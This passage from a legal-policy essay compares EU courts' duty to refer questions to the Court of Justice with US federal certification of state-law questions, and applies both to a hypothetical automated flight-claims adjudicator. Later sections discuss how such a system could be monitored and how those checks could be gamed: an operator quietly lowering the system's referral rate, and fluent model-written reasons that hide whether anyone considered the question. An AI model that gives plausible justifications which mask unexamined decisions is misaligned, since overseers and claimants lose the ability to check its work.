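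Conflicting decisions count for more than a lawyer's suggestion. If a court of last instance learns that courts have read the provision differently, within one country or in several, it must be particularly vigilant before concluding that there is no reasonable doubt. The Court did not require a reference whenever decisions conflict, however. A court of last instance may still find that some of the conflicting judgments are plainly wrong.

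In *Ferreira da Silva e Brito* (2015), employees of a charter airline lost their jobs when it closed, and the Portuguese airline TAP took over some of its flights and aircraft. Portugal's Supreme Court decided that this was not a "transfer of a business" under EU law and declined to refer. The Court of Justice accepted that a supreme court may find a point obvious even if lower courts have read it differently. But it held that the Portuguese court should have referred the question, because lower courts had disagreed on this concept and courts in several member states had repeatedly struggled with it. In *X and van Dijk*, also from 2015, the Dutch Supreme Court faced a question that a lower Dutch court had referred in a similar case. The Court of Justice held that this did not oblige the Supreme Court to refer too, or to wait for the answer.

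Finally, the Court held in *Consorzio* that a court of last instance must give reasons when it declines to refer, showing which of the three exceptions applies. François-Xavier Millet, in *Cilfit Still Fits*, says that the judgment changed acte clair slightly and that the duty to give reasons is new. *The CILFIT Criteria Clarified and Extended for National Courts of Last Resort* describes that duty as a way to limit national courts' discretion. Petrić (2021), in *How to Make a Unicorn*, accepts that the Court has partly clarified acte clair but finds the doctrine still unclear.

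Bobek's objection to guessing at other judges' minds therefore still stands. The Court reduced the work and asked judges to show some of it, but they must be convinced that other judges would agree with them, and they have no reliable way to find out.

### Permission to appeal

In *Consorzio*, the Court of Justice also confirmed that a court of last instance may decline to refer when the appeal is inadmissible under national procedure, for example because it was filed too late. The procedural rule must treat claims under EU law no worse than similar national claims, and must not make EU rights impossible to enforce in practice. The judgment left unclear what a supreme court had to do when it chose which cases to hear.

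*KUBERA*, decided on 15 October 2024, settled the point. A Slovenian company had bought cans of Red Bull in Turkey and shipped them to the port of Koper, where customs officers detained them on suspicion of trade mark infringement. The company lost in the lower court, then asked the Slovenian Supreme Court for permission to appeal and to refer a question about the customs rules. Under Slovenian law, the Supreme Court gives permission for questions that matter to legal certainty, the uniformity of the law or its development. It did not think this case met the standard, and asked the Court of Justice whether it could refuse permission without considering a reference.

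The Court of Justice held that before a court of last instance refuses permission to appeal, it must examine whether it has to refer the question of EU law that the applicant has raised. If it refuses without referring, it must give reasons that show which exception applies. National criteria for choosing important cases cannot replace the CILFIT exceptions, since a question can be unimportant to the development of Slovenian law and still have no clear answer in EU law.

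### *Remling* and the 11,047 judgments

The Dutch Council of State tested the duty to give reasons in a court with a much heavier caseload. Its immigration chamber is a court of last instance. Dutch law lets the chamber dismiss an appeal with a short standard formula if the complaint cannot lead to annulment. The formula states that the appeal fails, that this finding needs no further reasons, and that the case raises no question the court must answer for the sake of legal uniformity, the development of the law or legal protection generally.

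The case that led to *Remling* (a fictitious name) concerned a Moroccan man whose wife and children were Dutch. The Dutch authorities refused him a residence permit because he already held one in Spain. He relied on a 2017 judgment of the Court of Justice about parents of EU citizens. The first court held that he had to prove either that his children had no residence permits in Spain or that they could not get them. On appeal he argued that Dutch courts disagreed about this burden of proof, and asked for a reference. The Council of State thought the Court's case law already supplied the answer and was ready to use its formula, but it first asked the Court of Justice whether it could do so without naming the exception it relied on.

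The Council of State defended the formula by citing its caseload. Between 2020 and 2023, the chamber gave 11,047 judgments on the merits, with summary reasons in 85 percent of them, or roughly 9,400. EU law had a growing influence on immigration cases, and appellants often asked for references, sometimes without explaining why. The Council argued that answering each request under the CILFIT exceptions would take a lot of time. It also said that it examined every appeal fully, even if the judgment did not show this, and that the first court had already heard both sides and given full reasons.

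The argument deserves some sympathy, because the Dutch legislature had opened appeals to everyone in immigration cases, and short judgments were the downside of that choice. But the figures cover all the chamber's judgments on the merits and don't show how many of the 9,400 raised a question of EU law, so the extra work could be much smaller than the total suggests.

On 24 March 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the argument. A country may allow summary judgments to save time, but a court of last instance must still set out "specifically and concretely" why one of the exceptions applies. Finding that the case meets the national conditions for a summary judgment is not enough.

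Under EU law, the duty to explain applies when a party relied on EU law, even if no party asked for a reference. It also applies when neither party relied on EU law but the court was allowed or required to raise a binding rule of EU law itself. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate treaty on human rights, expects an explanation only if a party has asked for a reference.

The Court then explained that a court of last instance may give its reasons by expressly adopting the lower court's grounds, if the lower court explained why the question was irrelevant, already answered or beyond reasonable doubt. This could save the Dutch judges a good deal of work in some cases. But the Council of State had admitted using its formula even where the lower court had rejected a request for a reference without proper reasons, or had not examined it at all. In those cases it has no adequate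 grounds to adopt and must write its own reasons, specific to the facts and law of the dispute.

Those reasons can generally be short when the question is irrelevant. If the question is materially identical to one that the Court of Justice has answered, citing the earlier ruling may be enough. The judges may need to explain more if the issues differ but settled case law still resolves the point. This could matter to the Moroccan man, who complained that Dutch courts disagreed about what the 2017 judgment required.

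Courts generally have to give the fullest reasons when they rely on acte clair. The judges must consider the special features of EU law, the difficulty of interpreting it and the risk of conflicting decisions. They must also explain why they are convinced that the point would be equally obvious to the other courts of last instance and to the Court of Justice, but they do not have to establish in detail that those courts would reach the same interpretation. This is a further concession to Bobek's complaint, since judges need to give only a reasoned estimate rather than a proof.

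Guillermo Íñiguez, a researcher at Yale Law School, told Courthouse News that litigants would better understand why their cases stayed in national courts, and might in some legal systems be able to challenge a refusal to refer. Hilpold (2026), in *Per Aspera ad Astra*, expects courts of last instance to find it somewhat harder to refuse, but sees limits that the *Remling* judgment could not remove. Individuals still have no right to a reference, and the CILFIT criteria are unchanged. A court can comply with *Remling* even if the specific reason it gives is wrong, and the litigant then depends on whatever sanctions exist for failing to refer.

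## When a US federal court certifies a question instead of predicting the answer

No American court has a duty to refer like the one Article 267 places on courts of last instance. Even where certification is available, a federal judge may answer an unsettled question of state law herself. In a 2021 survey of 759 federal judges, 79 percent had faced at least one such question between 2016 and 2020. How federal judges handle these questions is the best available evidence of what decision-makers do when referral is optional, as it would be for an automated adjudicator with no duty to refer.

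### Abstaining, certifying or guessing

A federal court can abstain, suspending its own case while the parties take the state-law question to the state's courts. The US Supreme Court ordered this in *Railroad Commission of Texas v. Pullman* (1941). Texas regulators had required a conductor to be in charge of every sleeping car. The conductors were white, and the porters who had been running some cars alone were Black. The Supreme Court told the federal judges to wait until the Texas courts had decided whether the regulators had the power to make the order. If the regulators didn't have that power, no court would need to decide whether the order violated the Constitution.

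Federal courts may abstain only in narrow circumstances. In *Meredith v. Winter Haven* (1943), the Supreme Court held that difficulty in working out state law does not by itself excuse a federal court from deciding a dispute between citizens of different states. Abstention is also slow and expensive. Schaffer and Herr explain in *Why Guess?* (2010) that the parties must start a new case in the state courts, take it through any appeals and then return to federal court. Even then, the state's highest court may have declined to hear the question.

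Certification sends the question straight to the state's highest court and leaves the rest of the case in federal court. An Erie guess is even faster, because the federal judges predict that court's answer themselves from existing state decisions. It is also the only option that an automated adjudicator could use without help.

### How federal judges predict state law

For a while after *Erie*, federal courts had to follow almost any state decision, even one from a low-ranking court. *Predicated Predictions* (Clerkin, 2021) describes how this changed. Arthur Corbin, a law professor, argued in 1941 that a federal court should "use its judicial brains, not a pair of scissors and a paste pot". In 1948 the Supreme Court let federal judges disregard an unpublished ruling that South Carolina's own courts would have given little weight. In 1956 it followed a 1910 Vermont decision, but only after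 noting that no later ruling, judicial remark or legislative development had cast doubt on it.

The federal appeals courts concluded that they must decide as if they were the state's highest court. If they think that court would overrule one of its precedents, they don't follow it.

Some dispute that federal courts should predict state law. Glassman (2006), in *Making State Law in Federal Court*, points out that *Erie* never required them to. He compares a state's decisions to data and its law to the function that connects them. If several functions fit the decisions, he thinks the federal judge should choose the one with the best result. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group, by contrast urged the Supreme Court to hold federal judges to existing state doctrine. The federal appeals court for the western states had found that Uber owed certain people a special duty that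 neither California's nor Washington's highest court had recognised.

A trained model fits a function to past decisions more literally than Glassman had in mind. But his argument assumes a judge who has the authority to choose among the functions, and a model does not have that authority.

Some judges have tried to predict a state court's ruling by studying the records of its individual judges. Clerkin reports the objection of another law professor, Michael Dorf, that this makes the law look like the personal preferences of whoever holds office. Software might be very good at this kind of prediction, but Dorf's objection would still apply.

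### Predictions that state courts rejected

Clerkin collected 97 cases in which a federal court predicted that a state's highest court would abandon its own precedent. State courts later confirmed fewer than half of these predictions. He looked only at an unusually bold kind of Erie guess, so his result doesn't show that most Erie guesses are wrong. Some of the 97 predictions were also still untested when he wrote. In 1992, for example, a federal judge predicted that Pennsylvania would drop a rule that stopped new businesses from recovering lost profits, and the state's Supreme Court had not yet returned to the subject. Even a rejected guess may have been right when the federal court made it, since the state court could have changed its mind later.

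Federal courts' predictions can also be wrong when there is no precedent to follow. Gerda DeWeerth owned a Monet that disappeared in Germany at the end of the Second World War, and she traced it to a buyer in New York. In 1987 the federal appeals court there predicted that New York would require owners to search diligently for stolen art, so she lost the painting. In 1991 New York's highest court rejected that requirement in a case brought by the Guggenheim foundation. DeWeerth asked the federal court to reopen her case, but in 1994 it refused because it gave priority to the finality of its judgment.

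A wrong prediction can affect many more people if other courts follow it. In 2009 the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania predicted that the state would adopt a newer version of the law on defective products. The state's Supreme Court expressly declined to do so in 2014, but until then the federal court kept applying the newer version. The result of a lawsuit in Pennsylvania could therefore depend on whether a state or federal court heard it, which *Erie* was meant to prevent. In Florida a similar split, over which state's law governs a contract, lasted from 1990 to 2006. Tennessee's courts still apply a cap on damages that a federal court predicted they would strike down, according to the Federalist Society's *Certification of State-Law Questions by Federal Courts*.

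Federal courts can also base one prediction on another. In 1957 a federal court predicted that Mississippi would let injured people sue a manufacturer they had not bought from directly. In 1962 another federal court relied on that prediction to make the same one. Mississippi's highest court did not confirm that they were right until 1966, so for nine years the most recent decisions on this point of Mississippi law came from federal judges. An automated adjudicator that learned from its own earlier decisions would build predictions on one another faster, and would look more certain each time.

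### *Lehman Brothers* and the choice to certify

The US Supreme Court had praised certification in *Clay*, but *Certification Comes of Age* (Ripple and Gallagher 2020) notes that *Lehman Brothers v. Schein* (1974) was the Court's first guidance on when to certify.

Lum's was a Florida company whose shares traded in New York. According to its shareholders, its president told a man at Lehman Brothers that earnings would be disappointing. The news reached an investment firm, which sold 83,000 shares before the public found out. The shareholders sued in a federal court in New York, demanding that the people involved hand over their profits to the company. New York law would have supported them, but Florida law governed, and no Florida court had decided the question. Two of the three federal appeals judges thought that Florida's courts would probably follow New York law.

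The Supreme Court set their judgment aside and told them to reconsider whether to certify the question. It said that certification saves time and resources in the long run and seemed especially suitable here, because the question was new and the judges were working far from Florida. But it said that each federal court has discretion over whether to certify, even where state law is in doubt and the procedure is available.

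The appeals court then certified the question, and in 1975 the Florida Supreme Court declined to follow New York, which showed that the original guess had been wrong.

The Supreme Court has since pressed lower courts harder to certify questions, but it has not required them to. In *Arizonans for Official English v. Arizona* (1997), quoted by Schaffer and Herr, it called speculation about a state statute that the state's courts have not interpreted "particularly gratuitous" when those courts are willing to answer.

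### What makes a question suitable

State law sets the minimum conditions. Minnesota's statute, which follows the uniform act, is typical. The question must be one of law, so the federal court cannot refer disputes of fact. The state must have no appellate decision, statute or constitutional provision that already controls the answer. The answer must also be capable of determining an issue in the pending case, though some states require an answer that could determine the whole case. In *CILFIT* terms, the American conditions exclude irrelevant questions and those already answered. They have no equivalent of acte clair, since a judge who finds the answer obvious can decline to ask.

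Even when a question meets the conditions, the judge can choose whether to certify it. A Federal Judicial Center study in the early 1980s, requested by federal judges in the western states, identified factors including whether the question involved a new or uninterpreted state statute, how important it was to avoid conflict with later state decisions, and whether the judge had found state courts' answers useful in the past. *Lehman Brothers* adds the judge's distance from the state. Schaffer and Herr found that the federal appeals court for Minnesota and its neighbours had certified narrow and unusual questions, such as whether a legal disability could suspend a Nebraska time limit on product claims.

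The stage of the case matters too, though courts disagree about how. In 2008, that same appeals court refused to certify a question because further delay seemed undue after the trial court had ruled and the parties had argued the appeal. The appeals court for the western states, however, often certifies questions after argument.

Software could check the formal conditions fairly well by searching for a controlling decision and testing whether different answers would change the result of a claim. The other factors require judging which questions a state would want to settle for itself, which was the main issue in the best-known recent dispute over certification.

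### *Mckesson v. Doe*

In July 2016, during a Black Lives Matter protest in Baton Rouge, an unidentified person threw a rock or a piece of concrete that hit Officer John Ford in the face and injured him badly. Ford sued DeRay Mckesson, a prominent activist, alleging that he had negligently led protesters onto a highway when a violent clash with the police was foreseeable.

The trial court dismissed the claim in 2017. Two years later the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, revived the negligence claim, holding that Louisiana law allowed it and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech did not prevent it.

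Mckesson took the free-speech issue to the US Supreme Court, which declined to decide it in 2020. The issue would arise only if Louisiana law allowed this kind of claim, and the justices considered the Fifth Circuit's reading of that law "too uncertain a premise". Above the Law's *Ninth Circuit Trends In Certifying State Law Questions* quotes the justices' two reasons why the Fifth Circuit should have certified the question. The dispute raised new issues that particularly needed the state courts' judgment, and an answer would show whether state law really conflicted with the First Amendment. The justices also described this area of law as "laden with value judgments".

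The Fifth Circuit then certified two questions. It asked whether Louisiana recognises a duty not to negligently precipitate somebody else's crime, and whether a rule restricting claims by professional rescuers barred Ford from recovering damages. In 2022 the Louisiana Supreme Court answered that the duty exists and that the rule did not bar Ford's claim, so Ford's suit could continue.

The Fifth Circuit had predicted the answer on duty correctly. Referring the question was still reasonable, because a "no" would have ended the case without a ruling on free speech. After the "yes", the federal judges had to return to the constitutional question they had started with. Justia's *Doe v. Mckesson* (2023) reports that in 2023 they again allowed the negligence claim and rejected Mckesson's free-speech defence.

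The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in April 2024. *Fifth Circuit Rules Against Civil Rights Activist DeRay Mckesson*, by the ACLU, which represents him, notes that Justice Sonia Sotomayor drew attention to *Counterman v. Colorado*. In that decision, issued eleven days after the Fifth Circuit's 2023 ruling, the Supreme Court held that negligence is too low a standard for punishing threats.

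By then the parties had gathered evidence, and the trial court found nothing in it to show that Mckesson had led the protesters or caused the injury, so it ruled for him without a trial. In *Ford v. McKesson*, Judge Edith Jones (2026), writing for a divided panel, reversed that ruling on 19 March and sent the case to a jury. She wrote that her own court and the Louisiana Supreme Court had already held that the facts were enough for a jury to find that Mckesson's actions caused the injury.

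The full court voted 10–6 on 30 July 2026 not to rehear the appeal. In a dissent published with the Fifth Circuit's *Ford v. Mckesson* (2026), Judge Don Willett objected that Louisiana's judges could not have made any such finding, because they had answered on "the pleadings alone", with no evidence and before anyone had tested Ford's allegations. He urged the Supreme Court to step in.

Willett seems right about what Louisiana decided, whatever one thinks of the free-speech issue, because the federal courts still had to establish the facts. An automated adjudicator with 2,000 claims on hold would likewise have to establish the facts of each claim before applying the answer. If the answer assumed that an airline had received a day's warning of a strike, the system would need to check whether that was true in each claim.

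### How often federal courts certify

The Federal Judicial Center later examined 220 certification events from 2010 to 2018 in three federal appeals courts. The courts' respective certification rates were 92, 49 and 17 percent of the cases in which someone raised certification. These rates exclude cases in which the judges met an open question and made an Erie guess without anyone mentioning certification.

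Suppose a court meets 100 open questions. Someone raises certification in ten of them, and the court certifies nine. Its certification rate is 90 percent, although it answered 91 of the 100 questions itself. A court whose lawyers constantly ask for certification could have a much lower rate and still certify more questions. Measuring an automated adjudicator by the share of flagged questions it referred would be misleading in the same way, because that share leaves out the questions it never flagged, which would do the most harm. Finding those would require people to review a sample of the claims the system treated as routine.

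In the study, the court made most of the certifications on its own initiative. Above the Law reports the same pattern in questions that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, sent to California. Since 2002, only 11 of 47 certifications had followed a party's request. The judges usually acted after oral argument, and sometimes as late as the rehearing stage. The article suggests that they conferred after argument and agreed that existing law did not settle the point.

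The parties have reasons not to request certification. It adds expense, and a party who expects the federal judges to predict state law in its favour has nothing to gain from asking the state court. So a system that waited for passengers or airlines to request a reference would probably miss most of its open questions. It would also lack arguments from lawyers on both sides, which the Ninth Circuit judges had when they noticed their open question.

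Half of the eight judges who appeared most often on the certifying panels had earlier served on state courts. The article suggests that former state judges may be more willing to leave state policy to state judges. That is plausible, but eight judges is a small sample, and longer-serving judges have had more chances to certify.

### Long's case against certification

Most judges and scholars who write about certification approve of it. *Against Certification* (Long 2009) argues that it belittles the state courts it is supposed to respect, and that federal courts should almost never use it. Long illustrates his objection with a story about two brothers who have to tidy their room. The older one offers to do half the work if he can choose which half, and the younger one happily agrees. The older one then chooses the top half of the room, which leaves his brother to clear the floor.

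Long thinks federal courts that certify questions keep the federal issues and hand the state ones to state courts, as if state law were foreign and of little national importance. He would rather federal judges engage with state law and decide the open questions themselves. State courts could then adopt, reject or improve on those decisions.

He also thinks certification lets federal judges be cautious by shifting a burden to state courts. The judges avoid making a broad ruling on an open point by asking a state court to make one, although that court might have preferred to wait for a case of its own.

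Supporters of certification reply that a wrong guess is unfair to the party who loses. Long responds that lower state courts make mistakes too, and that a state's highest court does not exist to correct every error. A federal court's mistake about state law may do less damage, because it binds only federal courts, while a state appeals court's mistake can remain precedent within the state.

This comparison leaves out an important difference in appeals. Someone who loses in a lower state court can ask the state's highest court to hear the case, but someone who loses on an Erie guess cannot, because federal judgments cannot be appealed to state courts. DeWeerth could not put her question to New York's judges, and their answer in someone else's case came too late for her. Schaffer and Herr add that people cannot safely plan their affairs around a federal prediction that a state court may later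 reject.

State judges do not seem to feel belittled, either. Ripple and Gallagher cite a 1995 survey in which federal and state judges were overwhelmingly positive about certification. State courts can also decline a certified question, so nobody forces them to take part. Long could fairly respond that people can be pleased with an arrangement that is bad for them. Still, judges who have answered certified questions know what the work is like, so their approval is some evidence that certification does not belittle them.

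Another objection to Long concerns the authority of federal courts. Clerkin describes law professor Bradford Clark's argument that state courts may make common law for their state but federal courts may not. If Clark is right, a federal judge who settles an open question the way Long recommends is using a power she does not have under the Constitution. Glassman disagrees, because he thinks judges cannot apply unsettled law without using their own judgment.

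Long's proposal suits federal judges much better than it would suit software. It depends on a federal decision being one opinion among several, with published reasons that state judges can read and answer. Even if an automated adjudicator published its reasons, a higher court could correct them only if someone brought a case, and few people do that over a small claim.

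## Courts that should refer and do not

An American federal judge may guess at state law without breaking any rule, but an EU court of last instance breaks one if it wrongly decides an open question itself instead of referring it. The losing party cannot appeal. The consequences of such a breach matter for an automated adjudicator, because a duty to refer has little effect if whoever runs the software can safely ignore it.

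### What national counts can show

In 2025 Italian courts sent the Court of Justice 110 requests for preliminary rulings, Polish courts 63, German courts 61, Austrian courts 47, Bulgarian courts 42 and French courts 17. These figures are from *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*, by Gaudissart, the Court's deputy registrar. German courts also sent more than 20 requests that the Court passed to the General Court, the EU's lower court. Since 2024 the General Court has answered questions in a few fields, including air passengers' rights, so questions from the hypothetical flight-claims system would normally go there.

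Bulgaria has fewer than 7 million people and France about 68 million, so Bulgarian courts referred roughly 25 times as often per head. This gap may not show that French courts refer too little, because a single dispute can change a country's total. Half of Italy's requests arrived in February, and Gaudissart attributes the high Italian total largely to one subject, the meaning of a "safe country of origin" in asylum law. More than half of Poland's requests concerned consumer contracts and loans.

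The ranking also depends on whether and how one adjusts for a country's size. German courts have sent the most requests overall, but between 2009 and 2023 Germany ranked 15th relative to population, 20th relative to its number of judges and 12th relative to new cases in its lower civil and administrative courts. Italy, France, Spain and Poland were also below average. This may be because courts can use the answers to each other's questions, so a country with ten times as many judges doesn't need to ask ten times as many questions. But new laws and new facts keep raising open questions, and the large countries are unlikely to have run out of them.

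These figures do not show which courts broke their duty to refer. Lower courts, which mostly have no such duty, have made 68 percent of all German references, so a country could have a high total even if its supreme court never referred a question. To find wrongful refusals, one would need to examine cases in which a court of last instance decided an open question without referring it, and a count of references leaves those cases out.

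### Why judges refer or hold back

Nilsson (2026), in *The Questions That Never Came*, searched Swedish judgments for refusals to refer as well as references. Among about 1.5 million judgments from 2013 to 2021, he found 728 cases in which a court mentioned a possible reference, and only 60 of them led to one. He counted each group of near-identical cases as one because a single Stockholm court had produced more than 1,000 such cases in spring 2020.

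The parties raised the idea of a reference in 92 percent of the cases, and the judges turned down about 95 percent of their requests. Judges raised it themselves in only 36 cases but referred 25 of them, which made up 42 percent of all references. They did not seem to mind opposition, since they referred 11 of the 12 cases in which they had raised the idea and at least one party objected.

Swedish courts of last instance granted 14 percent of parties' requests for a reference, compared with about 2 percent in courts of first instance and 1 percent in intermediate appeal courts. Nilsson thinks the duty to refer probably explains part of the difference. The many refusals do not prove that Swedish courts broke the duty, because some requests were weak. In 85 of them, a party wanted a reference only if it would not win without one, and only one of those succeeded. Nilsson cites earlier Swedish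 research which found that lower courts decide at least 1,200 cases by applying existing EU case law for every question they refer. But his method could not detect open questions that nobody mentioned, and it missed most cases in which a supreme court refused permission to appeal.

In *Irish Courts and the European Court of Justice*, Krommendijk (2020) studied why Irish courts made 45 references between 2013 and 2018, after only 44 in Ireland's first thirty years of EU membership. He read every decision to refer from those six years, along with the refusals he could find, and interviewed 28 people, most of them judges. He attributes the increase to new judges who knew more EU law and were more willing to refer, good experiences with earlier answers, more litigation based on EU law, and a fairly faithful application of the CILFIT criteria. He found little support for a popular theory that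 judges refer strategically, to get round a higher court or challenge the legislature. He looked for such motives in the decisions as well as the interviews, because judges might not admit to them when asked.

German judges have reported less knowledge of the referral procedure and less trust in the Court of Justice. In a 2011 survey for the European Parliament, 65 percent of the German judges and prosecutors who replied said they knew little or nothing about how to refer a question, compared with 13 percent in Ireland. Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though, since the figure was 44 percent in Austria, which refers often. In another survey, by the political scientist Juan Mayoral, about 69 percent of German judges trusted the Court, the lowest share among the countries he compared.

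German procedure also makes it easy for a lower court to allow an appeal and let a higher court decide whether to refer. A civil claim below a set value (€600 in 2025) can be appealed only if the first judge permits it. If she does not, her own court has the duty to refer. A local judge hearing a €250 flight claim without lawyers may not realise this.

### Infringement proceedings

The European Commission can sue a member state whose courts break EU law. Its case against France began with companies that wanted to recover tax paid on dividends from foreign subsidiaries. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, had already referred questions in the dispute. It then decided, without making another reference, that France did not also have to take account of tax paid by the subsidiaries' own subsidiaries.

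Wolters Kluwer's *Judicial Infringements at the Court of Justice* recounts that companies complained to the Commission, which then took France to court. In *Commission v France* (2018), the Court of Justice disagreed with the Conseil d'État about the tax and held that the French court should have referred the question. According to *A Dialogue of Unequals* (2019), this was the first time the Court had found a member state in breach because its court of last instance had failed to refer. The Court treated its own disagreement as a sign that the answer had not been obvious. This is a little unfair to the French judges, who could not have known what the Court would later say.

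It has happened only once more, in a 2024 judgment against the United Kingdom, as Peter Hilpold notes in Verfassungsblog's *When National Courts Say No* (2026). The threat of proceedings may achieve more than those two rulings suggest. In 2004 the Commission began proceedings over the way Sweden's highest courts handled references. Sweden responded with a law requiring those courts to give reasons when they refuse to refer, and the Commission never took the case to the Court of Justice.

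### Suing the state for damages

Gerhard Köbler, a professor in Austria, claimed a pay supplement for long service, but Austria would not count his years at universities in other member states. The Austrian administrative court referred a question to the Court of Justice, then withdrew it and ruled against him. He sued the state. In *Köbler* (2003) the Court of Justice held that a state may have to compensate people harmed by a judgment of a court of last instance, but only if that court manifestly breached EU law. It thought the Austrian court should not have withdrawn its question, but it did not consider the breach manifest, so Köbler received no compensation.

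The airline employees in *Ferreira da Silva e Brito* also sued their state after Portugal's Supreme Court wrongly failed to refer. Portuguese law allowed damages for a judgment only if another court had first set it aside, which was almost impossible for a Supreme Court judgment. The Court of Justice held in 2015 that Portugal could not impose this condition. The ruling removed an obstacle for the employees but did not award them damages.

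According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Liability for infringement of EU law* (2026), a press release on two judgments of 8 September, a failure to refer may help to establish state liability, but the national court must also have broken a rule that gives rights to individuals. Passengers could meet that condition, since the flight regulation gives them a right to compensation. They would still have to prove a manifest breach to recover €250. Hilpold's article describes state liability as more theoretical than practical so far.

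### Complaints about missing reasons

In Germany, a litigant can complain to the Federal Constitutional Court that a refusal to refer deprived him of his "lawful judge", because the constitution's guarantee also covers the judges in Luxembourg. The court intervenes only when the refusal was clearly untenable. Between 2010 and 2023 it ruled on 118 such complaints and upheld 29. But it rejects 97 or 98 percent of all constitutional complaints without a full decision, usually without publishing anything. If it filters complaints about references at the same rate, there were more than 4,500 of them, and about 0.6 percent succeeded.

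A litigant who fails there can go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which checks whether the national court explained its refusal to refer. *The obligation to give reasons for a refusal*, a summary by the Strasbourg court's registry, lists 24 cases up to February 2026. The court found a violation in seven and none in five, and declared the other twelve inadmissible. The registry chose the cases, so seven in 24 is not the success rate for all complaints.

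The European Court of Human Rights found the latest violation in *Gondert v. Germany* (2025). Heinz-Günter Gondert, a retired partner in a law firm, received three annual pension payments, while younger partners were entitled to five. He sued for age discrimination, claiming at least £552,000, and asked Germany's Federal Court of Justice to refer four questions. The court refused him permission to appeal and said only that it had considered whether it had to refer. The Strasbourg judges held that the German court should at least have indicated which CILFIT exception it was relying on.

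The Strasbourg court did not examine whether the German court was right about EU law, which it regards as outside its jurisdiction. Almost twelve years after Gondert first sued, it awarded him €3,000, plus €2,000 towards costs that he put at about €171,000. He had also made a precise request and argued for it in detail, as Strasbourg requires of applicants. A passenger who fills in an online claim form would be unlikely to do this without help.

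### Making judges pay

Some countries, including Italy, can hold judges personally liable for serious errors. Centro Petroli Roma ran a fuel warehouse there until the authorities suspended its licence. The company argued that the Italian rules conflicted with an EU directive and asked the Council of State to refer the question. The Council thought the rules were compatible but still made a reference, asking how to apply acte clair. The Court of Justice explained the test in 2022 without interpreting the directive. When the company repeated its request, the Council made a second reference because its judges feared liability if they refused.

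In June 2026, in *Centro Petroli Roma*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) held that judges may be personally liable only in exceptional cases: a serious violation of the law, arbitrary conduct or a denial of justice. Judges who give reasons for refusing to refer cannot be liable merely because they refused. The threat of personal liability had led the Italian judges to refer a case twice although they thought they knew the answer. A sanction that strong can produce needless references, which take up the Court's time.

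### What the operator of a machine would want

A model has no career or pride to protect and no personal reason to save time, and it can know the reference procedure thoroughly. But its operator, who has a budget, decides how much doubt there must be before it refers a question. A reference brings lawyers' fees, claims put on hold and complaints from people who are waiting, while a guess costs the operator almost nothing unless somebody finds out.

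The operator could make the software refer fewer questions without telling it to break the rules. It could slightly raise the level of doubt required for a reference, or train the model on old files in which human staff never referred anything. Even real court records could have this effect, because a model trained on Nilsson's Swedish judgments might learn that courts normally refuse requests for a reference.

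European law increasingly relies on written reasons to hold courts to their duty to refer, most recently in *Remling*. This works partly because writing takes effort. A judge who has to explain why a point is beyond reasonable doubt may discover while writing that it isn't, and she has to put her name to the explanation. Hilpold criticises the Strasbourg court for overlooking this effect on judges, but also warns that *Gondert* could lead to "better-worded refusals". Courts can easily cite the CILFIT exceptions, and hardly anyone checks whether they apply.

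A language model makes the problem worse because it can produce, within seconds, equally fluent explanations of why a point is obvious and why it is doubtful. Its reasons are therefore much weaker evidence than a judge's that anybody considered the question. They can still be useful where they contain something to check. A claim that the answer is obvious does not, but a claim that the Court of Justice has already answered the question can include the judgment and paragraph for a lawyer to look up.

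A fine for failing to refer would have to grow with the number of claims decided on the wrong answer. In the invented flight-claims example, a wrong answer to the largest open question costs passengers €500,000 a year, so an award the size of Gondert's would be too small to deter an operator. But if the operator paid heavily for missed questions and nothing for pointless ones, it would refer questions just to be safe, like the Italian judges.

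### Random audits

Human lawyers could review a random sample of the claims the software decided without referring, instead of trusting its reasons. The rarer an open question is, the larger the sample they need. Suppose the invented system decides all 200,000 claims and flags nothing. Its largest open question affects 2,000 claims, so a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. For one of the smaller questions, which affect about 83 claims each, the lawyers would need a sample of about 7,100 to have the same chance.

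If each claim took 15 minutes to review, a figure invented for this example, the larger sample would take one lawyer about a year. That sample would give each of the 25 questions at least a 95 percent chance of turning up. The 24 smaller questions are together worth about €500,000 a year in the example, so the work could pay for itself. The reviewers could save time by grouping claims by the provision that decided them and sampling from each group. They should check any grouping the software does, since it might put an open question in with settled ones.

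After finding the claim, the reviewer must also notice that the legal question is open. Crootof's worry about human supervisors applies here too, since a wrong answer repeated 2,000 times looks normal. It would be better for two lawyers to decide each sampled claim separately, without seeing the software's answer. If they disagree about the law, the point may well be open. Using two lawyers would double the cost but bring back the conflicting judgments that a single system never produces. Someone other than the operator would have to choose the sample and employ the lawyers.

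This seems the most promising alternative because only it can find a question nobody has raised. It has not yet been tried for this purpose, however, and two lawyers who share the same wrong assumption will both miss the question.

### A right to demand a reference

The parties could instead have a right to insist on a reference, which EU law does not give them. If Swedish courts had granted every request in Nilsson's data, they would have made about 700 references instead of 60. Many would have been pointless. Airlines could also use the right to delay payment, since one request might suspend thousands of claims. Passengers without lawyers would rarely know what to ask. They might get a chatbot to write the request, but then requests would take as little effort to produce as the software's refusals.

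A more modest right would let either side demand that a human lawyer decide whether the question is open. The lawyer could give more weight to requests that the other side accepts. In Sweden, when one party asked for a reference, judges made one about half the time if the other party supported the request or had no objection, but only 9 percent of the time if the other party opposed it. These figures don't prove that agreement caused the references, because parties may agree more readily when the question is a good one, but in that case agreement would still be a useful signal.

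The reference in *Airhelp* (2021) began when the airline SAS and a company that collects compensation for passengers jointly proposed questions to a Swedish court. The Court of Justice answered that a strike by the airline's own pilots did not excuse it from paying. The claim was for only €250, which gives an individual passenger little reason to pay for an answer, but claims companies have a reason because they handle many similar cases. Like American litigants, though, they have no reason to raise a question whose likely answer already suits them.

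### Publishing referral rates

Publishing the number of references a system makes would be the easiest check to introduce, but also the easiest for an operator to satisfy without changing how the system behaves. If an operator reported 25 references in a year, outsiders would not know whether the system should have made 30 or 300. The operator could also raise the number by sending easy questions or the same question repeatedly.

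The operator would do better to publish, for each disputed provision, the reading its software applies, the number of claims decided on that reading and the judgment cited for it. Passengers' groups, airlines and academics could then look for readings that lack good authority. The auditors should separately publish how many open questions they found that the software had missed. An operator that refers few questions could then show that it had few to refer, which France cannot show for its 17 references.

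## How a question is written, and when the higher court rewrites or refuses it

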